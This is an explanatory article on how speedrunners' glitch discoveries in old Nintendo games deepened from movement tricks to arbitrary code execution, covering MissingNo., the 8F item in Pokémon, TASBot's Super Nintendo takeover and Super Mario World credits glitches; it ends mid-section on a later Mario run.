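# How speedrunners' glitch discoveries deepened, from shortcuts to arbitrary code execution

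## What speedrunners search for, and how exploits differ in depth

Speedrunning means finishing a video game, or a defined part of one, as quickly as possible. Each such playthrough is called a speedrun, and the players call themselves runners. The practice goes back to time trials in arcade racing games. An online community formed around the 1993 shooting game *Doom*, which could save a player's inputs in a file small enough to share over the early internet. Thousands of games now have speedrunning communities, and many of those games are decades old. The program on a 1985 cartridge has not changed since, so runners get faster only by playing better or learning more about the program. Much of what they have learned concerns glitches, which are behaviours that the game's makers did not intend and that a player can trigger.

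Glitches range from those that save a fraction of a second on a jump to those that let the player reprogram the console during play. In several old Nintendo games, players started with small time-savers and found ways to reprogram the console after years or decades of searching.

### The clock, the categories and the rules

A console game advances in frames, each an update of picture and logic, at about sixty per second on American and Japanese machines. The console checks the controller once per frame. *What is a speedrun?*, an essay on Speed Demos Archive, one of the older speedrun sites, therefore treats a game as a branching tree, where the player's buttons select one of several possible next states in each frame. It describes a speedrun as a search for the path that reaches the ending in the fewest frames. With only two buttons, there are four options per frame (neither, either one,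 or both), which makes 4^60, or roughly 10^36, paths through a single second of play. A five-minute run lasts about 18,000 frames. Nobody can try every path, so success depends heavily on knowing which ones are worth trying.

Runners compare times within a category, a rule set with its own leaderboard. *Automating Speedrun Routing* (Groß, Zühlke and Naujoks, 2021) describes three that many games share. Any% requires getting from a defined start to a defined end by any permitted means, and is so named because the runner may finish with any percentage of the game completed. 100% requires completing every objective. Glitchless prohibits glitches. The details differ between games because each game's community sets its own rules, often by poll. Runners submit a video of their attempt, and volunteer moderators check it before it goes on the leaderboard. Most communities now use speedrun.com, which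 opened in 2014.

Twin Galaxies, an early record-keeper that had published time-trial records since 1982, barred wall jumps, walking through walls and other glitches that went against what it called "programmer intent". Engadget's *Five-minute Mario a world record?* (2007) contrasted this ban with a newer standard that allowed glitches. Speed Demos Archive had posted a run of *Super Mario Bros.* in five minutes flat, while Twin Galaxies still listed Scott Kessler's 5:08 as the record. Engadget attributed the eight-second gap to the ban, but Twin Galaxies also started its clock earlier, when the player pressed Start. Under a common timing rule, the two runs are about five seconds apart.

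Speed Demos Archive, which Nolan Pflug founded in 1998 for the shooter *Quake* and opened to all games in 2004, also began with stricter rules and loosened them gradually, according to its *Rule history*. Until September 2005, the site forbade runners to die on purpose to save time. It also banned leaving the boundaries of the game world and "mysterious warping" until some point between November 2007 and March 2009. After lifting those bans, it still prohibited glitches that skip almost the whole game. In a later version of its rules, the site tells players to use "every method at their disposal, including glitches".

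Speed Demos Archive allows glitches but bans cheat codes, even though programmers put the codes in on purpose and nobody intended the glitches. The site reasons that a glitch uses the game's own rules, whereas a cheat device or a cartridge pushed in crooked breaks them, and it chooses to count cheat codes as outside the rules too. It concedes in its essay that the codes would be fair on a purely technical view, and that it excludes them mostly because they make a run trivial. Even the any% category therefore has limits that people set as a matter of taste.

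The word "glitch" is also hard to define. The game scholar Ricksand points out that the glitchless rules for *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* came out of voting, and that they list allowed and banned techniques because no general definition would work. The Speed Demos Archive essay gives the example of *Street Fighter II*, whose developers did not intend consecutive hits to chain together. Players found that some did, and that accident became the basis of the combo systems in later fighting games.

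### Tool-assisted runs

A tool-assisted speedrun, or TAS, doesn't depend on human reflexes. Its author plays in an emulator, a program that imitates the console on a computer, and can advance the game one frame at a time, save its exact state before a hard passage, and reload until the passage goes right. The result is a frame-by-frame list of button presses that the emulator, and sometimes a real console, can play back.

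*Doom* players worked this way in the late 1990s, but many people first encountered the method in 2003, when a Japanese player known as Morimoto released an eleven-minute *Super Mario Bros. 3* video without making clear how he had produced it. Viewers took it for live play and felt cheated when they learned otherwise. People were still arguing about the method when MTV News' *Gamers Divided Over Freakish Feats Achieved With Tool-Assisted Speed Runs* described a 16:27 run of *Super Mario 64* by a player called Spezzafer, who had stopped and retried 26,109 times. The best unassisted time was then over nineteen minutes, and one runner gave up his attempt after watching the video. Spezzafer said that runners had found 99 per cent of the tricks he used.

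Human runners have also learned from tool-assisted speedruns (TASes), which give them a limit to aim for and quite often a method to follow. *Super Mario 64* normally requires 70 of its 120 stars before the final boss, and players once believed that only a TAS could finish it with none. In *A Practiced Practice*, Scully-Blaker recounts how FunilaSM64 did it by hand in 2011, in 6:41, repeatedly pausing the game to hit the right frames.

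TASVideos, the main archive of such runs, renamed its categories as speedrunners found stranger glitches. It once labelled runs that relied on heavy memory corruption "glitched" and treated conventional runs as any%. Its staff later reasoned that any% had to mean the fastest possible way to finish a game, so they gave that name to the memory-corruption runs and relabelled the conventional ones, using "11 exits" for *Super Mario World*, for example.

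### What sits in a console's memory

A console's memory is a long row of numbered cells. Each cell holds one byte, a value from 0 to 255, and the cell's number is its address. The NES, Nintendo's console of the 1980s, has 2,048 cells of working memory. The game uses them to store facts that change during play, such as where the character stands, how many lives remain, which level is loaded, and how many of each item the player carries. When the character walks right, the program adds to the value in the cells that hold the character's position.

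The program tells whether a cell holds a position or an item count only by its address. Suppose that a game stores six items in cells 100 to 105 and the number of the current level in cell 106. If a player picks up a seventh item and the program does not check whether the inventory is full, it writes the item's number to cell 106, and the game now has a different level on record. Writing a value to a place where it does not belong is called memory corruption.

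*Ocarina of Time* has a similar, real glitch. Zelda Dungeon's *Pure Luck (and Glitch Hunting) Shaves Minutes* quotes the glitch hunter MrCheeze on it. If the player makes the game load too many solid objects at once, the data describing their surfaces overflows its reserved space into the room's data. A patch of floor in a cave can then become an exit to the last castle.

Programs consist of bytes too. The processor's program counter holds the address of the next instruction. The processor fetches the byte at that address, carries out the matching operation and moves the counter on. In the cell for an enemy's horizontal position, the value 169 represents a place on the screen, but if the program counter of an NES reaches that cell, the processor treats 169 as an instruction to load the next byte into its working register. It treats 76 as an instruction to jump to the address given by the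 following two bytes. A player who can put 76 and two chosen values into three neighbouring cells has in effect written a jump instruction, which runs if the program counter reaches the first of those cells.

The player still has to get the counter there, and ordinary play gives no direct control over it. Glitches can provide that control in a couple of ways. One involves subroutines, short stretches of code that many parts of the game share. Before the processor enters a subroutine, it stores the address to return to in an area of working memory called the stack. When the subroutine ends, the processor takes the most recent address from the stack and continues from there. If a glitch has overwritten that address, the processor continues somewhere else. The other common way uses tables. A game may keep a list of addresses, one for the code of each type of enemy or item, and look up the right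 one by number. If the number is beyond the end of the list, the game reads whatever bytes come next as an address and jumps to it.

A modern computer would usually stop at this point, because its processor can mark regions of memory as data and block code from running there. The NES, the Super NES, the Game Boy and the Nintendo 64 lack this protection. Their designers had little reason to add it, because a console ran one program at a time, from a cartridge whose maker Nintendo had licensed, and only the customer operated it.

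What a player can overwrite varies with the hardware. A cartridge keeps its program in a read-only chip, while the Famicom Disk System, a Japanese add-on for the same console, copied games from disk into writable memory. According to HotHardware's *New Super Mario Bros Ace Trick Discovered After 40 Years*, code execution in *Super Mario Bros.* works only on the disk version because its memory is easier to change.

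Most accidents with the program counter end in a crash, because data such as positions and item counts rarely work as instructions. In March 2025 a player of the Japanese *Super Mario Bros. 2* posted a clip of one such accident. GamesRadar reported the runner Kosmic's explanation that, with the game's object slots arranged in a certain way, an obstacle called a firebar could load outside its proper memory, and that repeating the trick set off a chain reaction. The game usually then crashes, but a precise enough player can use the trick to win. Arbitrary code execution, or ACE, is the controlled version of such a crash. The player first arranges useful bytes, called the payload, in memory and then sends the program counter to them. The *Ocarina of Time* runner dannyb told Digital Trends that players can "essentially run any code we like from within the game". One thing they use is the name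 typed in at the start, which is a row of bytes the player chooses.

### Five steps of depth

The depth of an exploit is how much of the machine's state the player controls. The five-step scale below was devised for this reference. Runners do not use it, and many of them would care more about how much time an exploit saves. A deeper exploit does not always save more time. The first code-execution run of *Super Mario Bros.*, for example, is slower than the ordinary tool-assisted run that uses the game's built-in warps, as threecreepio and fellow authors state in their TASVideos submission.

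| Step | What the player controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Skilled play within the rules | The character, through the moves the designers supplied | Link, the hero of *Ocarina of Time*, travels backwards because it is faster (Groß and colleagues) |
| 2. Movement and collision glitches | Speeds and positions that the designers meant to rule out | Mario walks through a wall in *Super Mario Bros.* (Engadget) |
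| 3. Sequence breaks and wrong warps | Which part of the game comes next | Link slips through the closed Door of Time and skips three dungeons (Scully-Blaker) |
| 4. Memory corruption | Values in memory that normal play would not let the player set | Too many solid objects turn a cave floor into an exit (Zelda Dungeon) |
| 5. Arbitrary code execution | The instructions that the processor runs | The player's chosen name helps to bring on the ending of *Ocarina of Time* (Digital Trends) |

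Exploits often fit two rows of the table. The Door of Time trick uses a collision glitch to break the sequence, and the cave floor exploit uses corrupted memory to produce a wrong warp, where the game loads a different destination from the one the entrance should lead to. Here, an exploit belongs to the deepest step it involves, so the door trick is at step 3 and the cave floor exploit is at step 4. Step 4 also covers a much wider range of exploits than the other steps. One corruption may write a fixed value to a fixed memory cell, which might be useless, while another lets the player choose both the value and the address, which comes close to code execution. Step 5 more or less includes the steps above it in the table, because a player who can run their own instructions can set any writable value, including the level and the character's position.

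Academic writers have sorted the same material differently. Newman (2019), in *Wrong Warping, Sequence Breaking, and Running through Code*, studied *Ocarina of Time* and arrived at three categories of speedrunning activity, which Groß and colleagues describe. "Hidden affordances" are ways of getting the most out of mechanics the designers intended, such as the backwards travel, and they match step 1 well. "Exploiting inconsistencies" covers programming errors like clipping, where the character passes through solid geometry. This matches step 2, though it would presumably include the Door of Time as well. "Manipulation and reconstruction" means using the game's inner workings to create a connection in code between places that have none in the game's world or story. Groß and colleagues include Reverse Bottle Adventure in this category, a technique in which the player adds or removes inventory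 items by exploiting the numbers that identify items in the program.

Newman studies what speedrunning does to a game's story and spaces, and a broad third category suits that purpose. But the category is too broad to show whether search turns up new kinds of exploit, because a wrong warp, an altered inventory and a player-written program would all fall under it. Scully-Blaker divides runs into finesse runs, which respect the game's narrative boundaries, and deconstructive runs, which use glitches to break them. The zero-star *Super Mario 64* run counts as deconstructive, and so does a run of *Pokémon Yellow* in which the player rewrites the game's memory, steps out of his house and arrives in the Hall of Fame, although the *Pokémon* run is a step deeper on the scale above.

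### A proxy, and what more search does to it

That *Pokémon Yellow* run ends with 0:00 on the game's own clock and the player has no Pokémon. By the stated target it is close to perfect, but it would be odd to say that the player had beaten the game. "Reach the ending in the least time" is a proxy, a measurable target that stands in for what people really want, which here is something like mastery of the game. Under Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people optimise the measure. For example, exam results may be a fair guide to what pupils know until a school starts teaching only what raises them.

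Runners know that speed is a proxy for what they value. The Speed Demos Archive essay argues that for an unrestricted run the optimisation problem is the real game, and that in this sense "there is no such thing as a glitch". But it later brings in challenge, which completion time does not measure. It notes that when a new trick wipes out most of a category, runners often restore what they have lost by creating a separate category that bans the trick. Joel Yliluoma, who founded the site that became TASVideos, told MTV News that the main goal of his site's runs was aesthetic, so speed was a proxy for him too.

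The rules inside the cartridge stay fixed while people keep searching, and more searching may turn up new kinds of exploit or only variants of known ones. If it turns up only variants, new finds in a game that many people have searched for years should be at the same step as the old ones, and records should mostly fall by smaller and smaller amounts. An exploit at a deeper step than any known in that game, found after years of work at shallower steps, would be evidence that searching leads to new kinds. That evidence would be stronger if the deep exploit relied on the earlier finds. Otherwise, somebody with the right tools might have found it in the first month, and the length of the search would explain very little.

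Record times alone cannot show how deep an exploit goes. A clever route can save an hour without giving the player any control over memory, while the *Super Mario Bros.* code-execution run reached the deepest level of the scale and saved no time. Times also drop when rules change. A run that left the game world would have been inadmissible at Speed Demos Archive in early 2007 and might have set a record there in 2009, with no discovery in between. Emulators and readable copies of a game's code now let one person check in an afternoon what used to take a community months of play, so a late discovery may owe more to a new tool than to accumulated effort. Journalists also write about games with dramatic exploits more than games that thousands of people have searched without getting much deeper. *Super Mario 64* is one of the latter, which is a good reason to compare it with the games where players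 found the deepest exploits.

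## Pokémon Red, Blue and Yellow: from a stray creature to rewriting the game

Players of the first Pokémon games were corrupting the games' memory within about a year of release, many of them as children and without knowing it. In these games for the Game Boy, Nintendo's handheld console, the player walks from town to town, catches creatures called Pokémon and carries items in a bag. *Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Blue* came out in English in 1998, followed by *Pokémon Yellow*, a revised version. According to a post on TASVideos, by May 1999 the magazine *Nintendo Power* was describing how to meet a creature called MissingNo. and warning that it could harm the game. MissingNo. looked like a block of scrambled pixels, and the designers never meant anyone to see it.

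Children looked for the glitch because it multiplied their items. In the closing keynote of the programming conference RustConf (2020), the programmer Sean Griffin reported a survey of people who had owned the games. Of these, 87 per cent had known about the glitch at the time, and 80 per cent of those had heard of it by word of mouth, not online. People who answer a survey about a Pokémon glitch twenty years later are probably keener than most, but the glitch was certainly known beyond specialists.

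### How MissingNo. works

The player talks to an old man in Viridian City, who demonstrates how to catch a Pokémon. The player then flies to Cinnabar Island and swims up and down its east coast until MissingNo. appears. Afterwards, the bag holds 128 more of its sixth item. Griffin explained why these steps work using a disassembly, a readable version of the game's machine instructions that fans had recovered from the cartridge.

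Each square of the map consists of four smaller tiles. As the character moves, the game checks the lower right tile to determine whether a wild Pokémon can appear, then the lower left tile to determine whether to pick it from the area's list of water Pokémon or its list of grass Pokémon. On Cinnabar's shore, the right half of a square is water and the left half is land, so the water triggers the encounter but the game picks the Pokémon from the grass list.

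To save space on the cartridge, the programmers ran the old man's demonstration through the ordinary battle code, which prints the player's name. To print "OLD MAN" instead, the game writes that over the player's name and keeps a copy of the real name where the grass list normally goes. The copy is still there when the player flies to Cinnabar, because the flight crosses no grass and Cinnabar has none. When a player enters an area without grass, the game neither loads a new grass list nor clears the old one.

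At Cinnabar the game therefore reads the player's name as a list of Pokémon. The first letter sets how often Pokémon appear in grass, which has no effect on water. Each following pair of letters gives a level and then a species. Letters have codes from 128 upwards, so the levels exceed the game's maximum of 100. Griffin met a MissingNo. at level 168 because the second letter of the chosen name was "i", which has the code 168.

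So many children could do it because of how the species were numbered. The designers had planned 190 Pokémon, dropped or postponed 40 and added one at the last moment, and 39 of the vacant numbers lead to MissingNo. Several common letters and the marker that ends a name have those numbers as their codes. Every preset name in the game works.

The extra items come from the Pokédex, the game's record of the species a player has seen, which has one bit (a single 0 or 1) for each species. The game finds a species' place in the record by subtracting one from its Pokédex number. MissingNo. has number 0, and since a byte cannot go below 0, the result wraps round to 255, the place of a 256th species. The record holds only 151 species in 19 bytes, so the 256th bit is the top bit of the thirteenth byte after its end. The bag comes next in memory, with one byte for the number of different items and then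 two bytes for each item, its identifying number and its quantity. The thirteenth byte is therefore the quantity of the sixth item. Setting its top bit adds 128 to any quantity below 128, so Griffin's four Rare Candies became 132.

MissingNo. is thus memory corruption, but a weak form of it, since it always sets the same bit in the same cell. Players could decide only which item to put there. They had little idea of the cause, and rumours spread. Many believed that catching MissingNo. would ruin a saved game. Nintendo advised owners to release it, and to restart the game if the graphics stayed scrambled. According to Griffin's RustConf talk, catching it does not ruin the saved game, and looking at any other Pokémon's statistics clears the scrambling.

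### A bag with 255 items

By 2013, players had found a better use for MissingNo. than duplicating Rare Candies. According to Glitch City's *Obtaining a x255 stack*, a player with one of an item has 129 after meeting MissingNo., throws two away to leave 127, and meets it again to reach 255. A quantity of 255 causes trouble because the game also uses 255 to mark the end of the item list. When a stack leaves the bag, the game copies the later items up by one slot and stops at the first 255 it meets. If that 255 is a quantity, the copying stops too soon, and the large stack appears in two slots even though the game has lowered its count of items by one.

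A player can repeat this until the count is 0 while items remain in the bag's memory. Shops then refuse to trade because the player has nothing to sell, but the guards at Saffron City's gates will still take a Fresh Water stored past the end of the counted list. The game then subtracts 1 from the count of 0, which becomes 255. Torchickens (2013) described the method that August in *Number of items underflow glitch (Generation I)* and credited it to a tool-assisted run of *Pokémon Blue* by MrWint.

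A later version needs no guard. Glitch City's *Dry underflow glitch* credits it to luckytyphlosion and traces it to the menu code. When a player swaps two stacks of the same item, the game may merge them and lower its count of stacks. It shortens the menu if the new count is 1, but the programmers wrote no check for 0 because merging two stacks should leave at least one. The cursor can still reach the second slot, so merging once more takes the count from 0 to 255.

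The bag normally holds 20 items. When the item count is 255, the player can scroll past the twentieth slot, and the menu shows whatever comes next in memory as more items, two bytes to a slot. Throwing items away lowers the second byte of their slot, and swapping two items exchanges both bytes of their slots.

*Arbitrary code execution in Red/Blue using the "8F" item* (TheZZAZZGlitch, 2013) shows how this works with one swap. Programmers write addresses in hexadecimal, a base-16 notation that uses the letters A to F for the digits after 9. The bag's first slot begins at address D31E, which puts the thirty-fifth at D362 and D363. The game stores the character's horizontal position at D362. At the eastern edge of Celadon City that position is 49, the number of an item called the Nugget. D363 holds 1, so the menu shows a single Nugget in slot 35. The player throws away all but one of the 255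 X Specials in the first slot, then swaps the remaining one with the Nugget. This changes the stored horizontal position from 49 to 68, the X Special's number.

| Moment | Slot 1 (D31E, D31F) | Slot 35 (D362, D363) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 68, 1 (X Special) | 49, 1 (Nugget) |
| After the swap | 49, 1 (Nugget) | 68, 1 (X Special) |
| After 25 steps east | 49, 1 (Nugget) | 93, 1 (8F) |
| After a second swap | 93, 1 (8F) | 49, 1 (Nugget) |

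The swap moves the character to column 68 of a town that ends at column 49, and on screen the map wraps round to its western side. Each step east adds one to the value at D362, which changes the "item" in slot 35. When the value reaches 93, the player swaps that item into the real part of the bag.

At this stage the player can choose both the value and the address, within the memory that the menu covers. Bulbapedia's *Item underflow* notes that this is not yet code execution, because the game still treats the altered bytes as data.

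### An item that runs the player's code

Item 93, which the designers never made, provides the missing step. The menu labels it "8F" because the game reads a lift's floor names where the item's name should be. When a player uses it, the game's table of item code sends the program counter to address D163, where the data on the player's own Pokémon starts, according to Glitch City Laboratories' *8F*. The program counter then leaves the cartridge's program and moves through memory cells that the player filled by choosing a team.

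The team's data has to work as instructions. It has little room, so players use it only to send the program counter to the bag's data. TheZZAZZGlitch's post recommends a set-up from a player called Pigdevil2010. When the processor reaches the team's data, a pair of registers (small stores inside the processor) holds the address D163, and the team's instructions change that address one piece at a time.

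| What the player arranges | Bytes | What the processor does |
|---|---|---|
| A team of five Pokémon | 5 | Changes a register that plays no part |
| Pidgey in first place | 36 | Raises the first half of the address from D1 to D2 |
| Parasect second, Onix third | 46, 34 | Sets the second half to 34, or 22 in hexadecimal |
| Tentacool fourth, Kangaskhan fifth | 24, 2 | Skips two bytes |
| Pidgey's own record, which repeats its species number | 36 | Raises the first half from D2 to D3 |
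| Pidgey at exactly 233 health | 0, 233 | Does nothing, then jumps to D322 |

The game runs the player's items as code starting at address D322, the third slot of the bag. In TheZZAZZGlitch's thread, a player called Stackout posted a list of five items that can change any byte of memory to any value. To meet Mew, a Pokémon that the game does not otherwise offer, the player puts 21 Lemonades in the third slot. Lemonade is item number 62, and the processor reads 62 followed by 21 as an instruction to load 21, Mew's number. The next two items, 89 X Accuracies and 208 Carbos, set the address D059. The fourth item is 119 Poké Balls. The Poké Ball's item number, 4, does nothing useful, but the 119 writes Mew's number to that address. The last item is 201 Fresh Waters, and the 201 returns control to the game. Stackout tested the list on a real cartridge.

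Ordinary play allows no more than 99 of an item. To get the larger quantities in a list like this, TheZZAZZGlitch recommends using the old MissingNo. trick, which turns 99 of an item into 227, and throwing away the surplus.

Live runners use code execution too. Glitch City's *Pokémon Blue any% No Save Corruption speedrun route* describes a route that jumps to the credits without 8F. The route can fail by bad luck because the program counter passes through the memory that holds the game's clock before it reaches the payload.

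### Total control of *Pokémon Yellow*

TheZZAZZGlitch first posted about 8F in April 2013. By then a tool-assisted run had already taken complete control of *Yellow*, starting from a different glitch. If a player resets the console at the right moment during a save, the saved game loads with a Pokémon count of 255, and swapping creatures beyond the sixth then overwrites other parts of memory. A runner called gia used this to change the number of the character's current area to that of the Hall of Fame, where the game ends, and finished *Yellow* in 2:06.28. The change took effect only after a battle. According to TASVideos, the runner p4wn3r saved time by instead changing where the exit from the character's room led, which needed no battle. One of p4wn3r's runs took 1:36.95, and a later one, *Submission #2942* (p4wn3r, 2010), took 1:27.23.

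Robert McIntyre, who posts as bortreb, saw the 1:36.95 run and wondered what else its overlong item list could do. He wanted a "bootstrapping program", a small program that stores the player's button input in memory and can therefore build any other program (McIntyre, in *Pokemon Yellow Total Control Hack*). He needed about 92 numbers, each of which had to be part of both an instruction and a list of items that the game would let him own. About half of them only keep the list valid.

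In the run, the character's front door leads straight to a department store. McIntyre sells two glitch items there for 414,925 each and buys what he needs on every floor. He then deposits the items in order in the game's storage computer. The game normally merges separate deposits of the same item, which would spoil the program. He prevents this by keeping a glitch item numbered 255 at the top of the list, because the merging code reads that number as the end of the list. He throws the glitch item away when the program is complete.

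To run the program, McIntyre replaced an address that he could reach through the overlong bag. The address points to a routine that the game runs regularly for jobs such as checking for poison. He had named his rival "Lp/k" at the start of the game, and the bag menu shows that name as items too. He threw away "items" from the name until two of its bytes held the address of his program, then swapped them with the game's own address and closed the menu.

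The program made of items reads only four buttons, or half a byte, per frame. McIntyre used it to enter a second program that reads all eight buttons and can write anywhere in memory. The second was then used to enter a third, which also shows the bytes on screen as they arrive. FractalFusion, a TASVideos editor, replayed the run and reported in its submission thread, *Pokemon Yellow Total Control Hack*, that the three programs take up roughly 90, 200 and 730 bytes, and the payload about 4,300. The payload draws a picture and plays a song from the cartoon *My Little Pony*, which McIntyre chose to annoy people.

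TASVideos published the run on 5 December 2012. It lasts 12:51.87, eight times as long as the run that inspired it, and never reaches the end of the game. McIntyre made it entirely with bots that tried out button presses. In March 2013 the site replaced it with a run by FractalFusion that takes control of the game without leaving the first room and lasts 3:14.15, in honour of pi. MrWint's run of 5:48.28 appeared in 2017 and displays scenes from several other games inside *Yellow*, as Kotaku Australia (2017) reported. Code execution offered no advantage for finishing the game, however, and FractalFusion noted in 2014 that the fastest *Yellow* run still did not use it.

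McIntyre wrote that taking over the game would have been impossible without the address he overwrote. This was true of his own method, but nobody had surveyed all the others. Within five months, TheZZAZZGlitch had described another method, which uses *Yellow*'s counterpart to 8F, an item called "ws m", to run code from the Pokémon in storage.

### Through the Game Boy into the Super Nintendo

The Super Game Boy is an adapter cartridge that plays Game Boy games on a Super Nintendo (SNES). In January 2015, at the charity speedrunning marathon Awesome Games Done Quick, a team used *Pokémon Red* in this adapter to take over the SNES. Cecil, Liusvaara and Potter describe how they did it in *Pokémon Plays Twitch*. They had wanted to use *Yellow*, but its check for the adapter was unreliable, and *Red* had a published disassembly.

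The player was TASBot, a replay device that plugs into the console's controller ports and sends a prepared list of button presses. Cecil had mounted it on R.O.B., a toy robot that Nintendo once sold. The name TASBot dates from a demonstration a year earlier, in which the device programmed two simple games into *Super Mario World*. A wire to the console's expansion port let the device reset the machine at the right moment. It could send more through the controller ports than a player could, because it also set bits that no button controls and used a data line that ordinary controllers leave unconnected. The consoles and the game were unmodified.

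The attack began with the save trick from *Yellow*. *Red* protects most of a saved game with checksums, which are totals that reveal altered data, but they don't cover the number of Pokémon. The team's reset left that number at 255. Swapping the first and tenth Pokémon then set the number of items to 255 as well. By swapping and discarding items, the team turned the rival's name into a program of about a dozen bytes that reads the buttons. Some items crashed the game when thrown away, and others froze it when they appeared in the menu, so the order of swaps and discards mattered a great deal.

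The small program loaded another program, 39 bytes long, which sent two commands from the Game Boy side to the Super Nintendo. One writes any data to any address in the Super Nintendo's memory, and the other makes its processor jump to any address. Both are documented features of the adapter, so the team needed no further glitch to reach the Super Nintendo. They made the processor jump to the addresses where the console records its controllers' buttons, and from then on it ran the button presses as instructions. A little over three minutes into the input, TASBot was ready to send larger programs.

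Each stage existed mainly to load a faster one. The program made from the rival's name read about 30 bytes a second, while the final loader read 3,840. That was fast enough to show live messages from Twitch, the streaming site where people were watching the marathon, while the hero of *Red* appeared to join the conversation. More than 100,000 people watched the first showing on 4 January, but a faulty script kept the hero's lines from appearing. The full version ran on 11 January.

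The work had begun in August 2014, and much of it went into making the attack succeed outside an emulator. Liusvaara had to combine two emulators to imitate the adapter, and the result was still off by eight frames. Cecil found the size of that offset by trial and error on the real console, where each attempt took about five minutes.

### Sightings and explanations

The first run that took control of a Pokémon game came more than a decade after the first reports of MissingNo., but players did not spend all that time working out how MissingNo. worked. Torchickens, a prolific glitch researcher, passed on an explanation of the half-water shore squares in November 2014, in Glitch City Laboratories' *Official 1st Gen (Red/Blue and Yellow) Glitch Discussion*. By then players had been running their own code for two years. To do that, they needed to know what sits next to the bag in memory and which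 of those bytes the game treats as an address. With that knowledge, they could use MissingNo., which had not changed since 1998, to supply machine instructions as well as to multiply sweets.

The publishers could have explained the glitch much sooner. Bulbapedia's *Old man glitch* notes that the Spanish and Italian versions of *Red* and *Blue* fix it by making the shore squares count as water, so whoever made that change had evidently found the fault. Players had no source code and had to recover the program from the cartridge, so some of the delay was due to missing information rather than the difficulty of the problem.

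New observations also mattered. McIntyre and the Twitch team both started their exploits by interrupting a save, which has nothing to do with MissingNo., and the overlong bag depended on somebody noticing what happens to a stack of 255. But the later exploits clearly grew out of earlier ones. Cecil and colleagues trace theirs to McIntyre's, and his to earlier discoveries by others. McIntyre had joined the TASVideos forum only in September 2012, and the total-control run was his first submission. He brought programming skill and his own search tools, but he already knew from p4wn3r's run where to search.

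## Super Mario World: from the credits glitch to total control

*Super Mario World*, which Nintendo released for the Super Nintendo in 1990, has 96 exits, most of them goals at the ends of levels. Mario can skip most of them by taking Star Road, a set of built-in warps that leads to the last castle, where he fights the villain Bowser, after only 11 exits. TASVideos (2020) describes this as the shortest route the developers intended. The site has published thirteen tool-assisted runs of it, with times falling from 11:05.70 to 9:54.35 (TASVideos, *Game Version #3712 Super Mario World (USA).sfc*).

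The largest single gain, about 23 seconds, came around Christmas 2011. Most of it came from a glitch that a player called nathanisbored had found, according to the run's authors on TASVideos. The game stores a set of yes-or-no properties for each type of enemy, and one of them makes Yoshi, the dinosaur Mario rides, give Mario a power-up after eating that enemy. The programmers had switched this property on, apparently by mistake, for the Chucks, enemies in American football gear. It had no effect in ordinary play because another property makes Yoshi's tongue pass through them. Runners got round this by making a Chuck appear on Yoshi's tongue in place of something he had already caught. One kind of Chuck then produced an item that ends a level at once, and Mario used it to skip most of the first castle. Both the tongue swap and the Chuck power-up glitch became much more important later.

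### The first credits glitch

Late in 2011, while that run was still being made, a Japanese player called anta posted a file of button presses that reached the ending from Yoshi's Island 3, one of the first levels. His notes were in Japanese, which most of the TASVideos regulars could not read. A group of them worked out over Skype what the file did. Two programmers, p4plus2 and smallhacker, did much of the tracing. Another member, bahamete, posted an explanation on the site and put the chance of the glitch happening at about one in a billion, "or something ridiculous like this".

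The game keeps its moving objects, called sprites, in twelve numbered slots. When Yoshi has a sprite in his mouth, the game stores that sprite's slot number. Players already knew how to give Yoshi a "null sprite", a nonexistent object with slot number 255 (FF in hexadecimal). Masterjun, a German author of tool-assisted runs, did this by getting two Yoshis out of one block and letting the first die with a sprite in his mouth.

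When Yoshi spits out an object, the game calculates its horizontal position from Yoshi's and stores it in a table that starts at address E4. The game finds the right cell by adding the object's slot number to E4. A real object's slot number gives a cell in the table, but slot number FF gives 01E3, which is on the stack, so the position overwrites half of a return address. If Yoshi stands at exactly the right pixel, the processor returns to the wrong part of the game's program and runs three instructions, the third of which jumps to the cells where the game keeps its random numbers.

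From there, the processor reads the game's data as instructions. The most important bytes are in the list of positions where the console draws each piece of the picture. TASVideos gives the values Masterjun needed for the first published run.

| What the game had stored | Values (hexadecimal) | What the processor did |
|---|---|---|
| Three random-number bytes | 7C, 92, F7 | Jumped to the drawing list |
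| Position of a piece of Mario's cape | B0, F0 | Went back 16 bytes in the list |
| Position of a puff of smoke | A3, F0 | Loaded the horizontal position of some score digits, which was 26 |
| Position of a piece of Mario, drawn as Yoshi turned round | 81, 39 | Wrote 26 to the cell that holds the game mode |
| Horizontal position of another piece of cape | 60 | Returned to the game |

The game mode is a number that determines which part of the program runs. Mode 14 is ordinary play in a level, and mode 26 starts the fade to the screen that reads "The End". The bytes between the ones listed in the table could vary, as long as each formed an instruction of the right length and did not change the number 26 before it became the game mode.

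The random numbers took the most work. The game produces them in a fixed order, advancing each time something in the level uses one, and Masterjun had to advance it 1,197 times. A koopa, the game's turtle-like enemy, uses one number when it appears. A fish flopping on dry land uses three per bounce. The level doesn't normally have fish on dry land, but another glitch creates them. If Yoshi takes a switch that Mario has just flattened and spits it out quickly enough, a fish comes out, because the timer for the switch's disappearance shares a memory cell with a timer for spawning. Three koopas used three numbers, 396 bounces used 1,188, and six more koopas used the last six.

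This is step 5 on the depth scale, since the processor ran instructions that the player had arranged. But the code execution was very narrow, because each byte depended on a different object being in the right place and the program changed only one number. Masterjun's run took 2:36.40, about a quarter of the time of the warp route.

DarkKobold, a TASVideos judge, noticed that endings like this had appeared only in games that tool-assisted runners had worked on heavily: *Rockman* (the Japanese *Mega Man*), *Pokémon Yellow*, *Super Mario Land 2* and now *Super Mario World*. In the site's discussion, he wondered how many such glitches people were missing in less popular games. His examples fit the idea that long search leads to deeper exploits, but popular games also attract more people who can read machine code, so his list isn't enough to separate the two causes.

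### Shorter ways to the ending

Masterjun's next run, submitted in April 2013, took 1:39.74 and let the player write the program with the controllers. In *Submission #3957*, Masterjun (2013) describes the set-up as a long series of problems. In Yoshi's Island 2, a glitch with Yoshi's tongue makes a flying block release an object numbered FA, a number the designers never used. The game looks up the address of that object's code, gets the wrong one, and sends the program counter to the drawing list.

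Writing the whole ending there would have taken eleven exact bytes, which Masterjun doubted was possible. But he needed only three, 4C 18 42, to make the processor jump to address 4218, where the Super Nintendo records the buttons held on its controllers. An object's horizontal and vertical positions could supply 4C and 18. The third byte had to be the object's picture number, and picture 42 belongs to the same kind of switch that had produced the fish.

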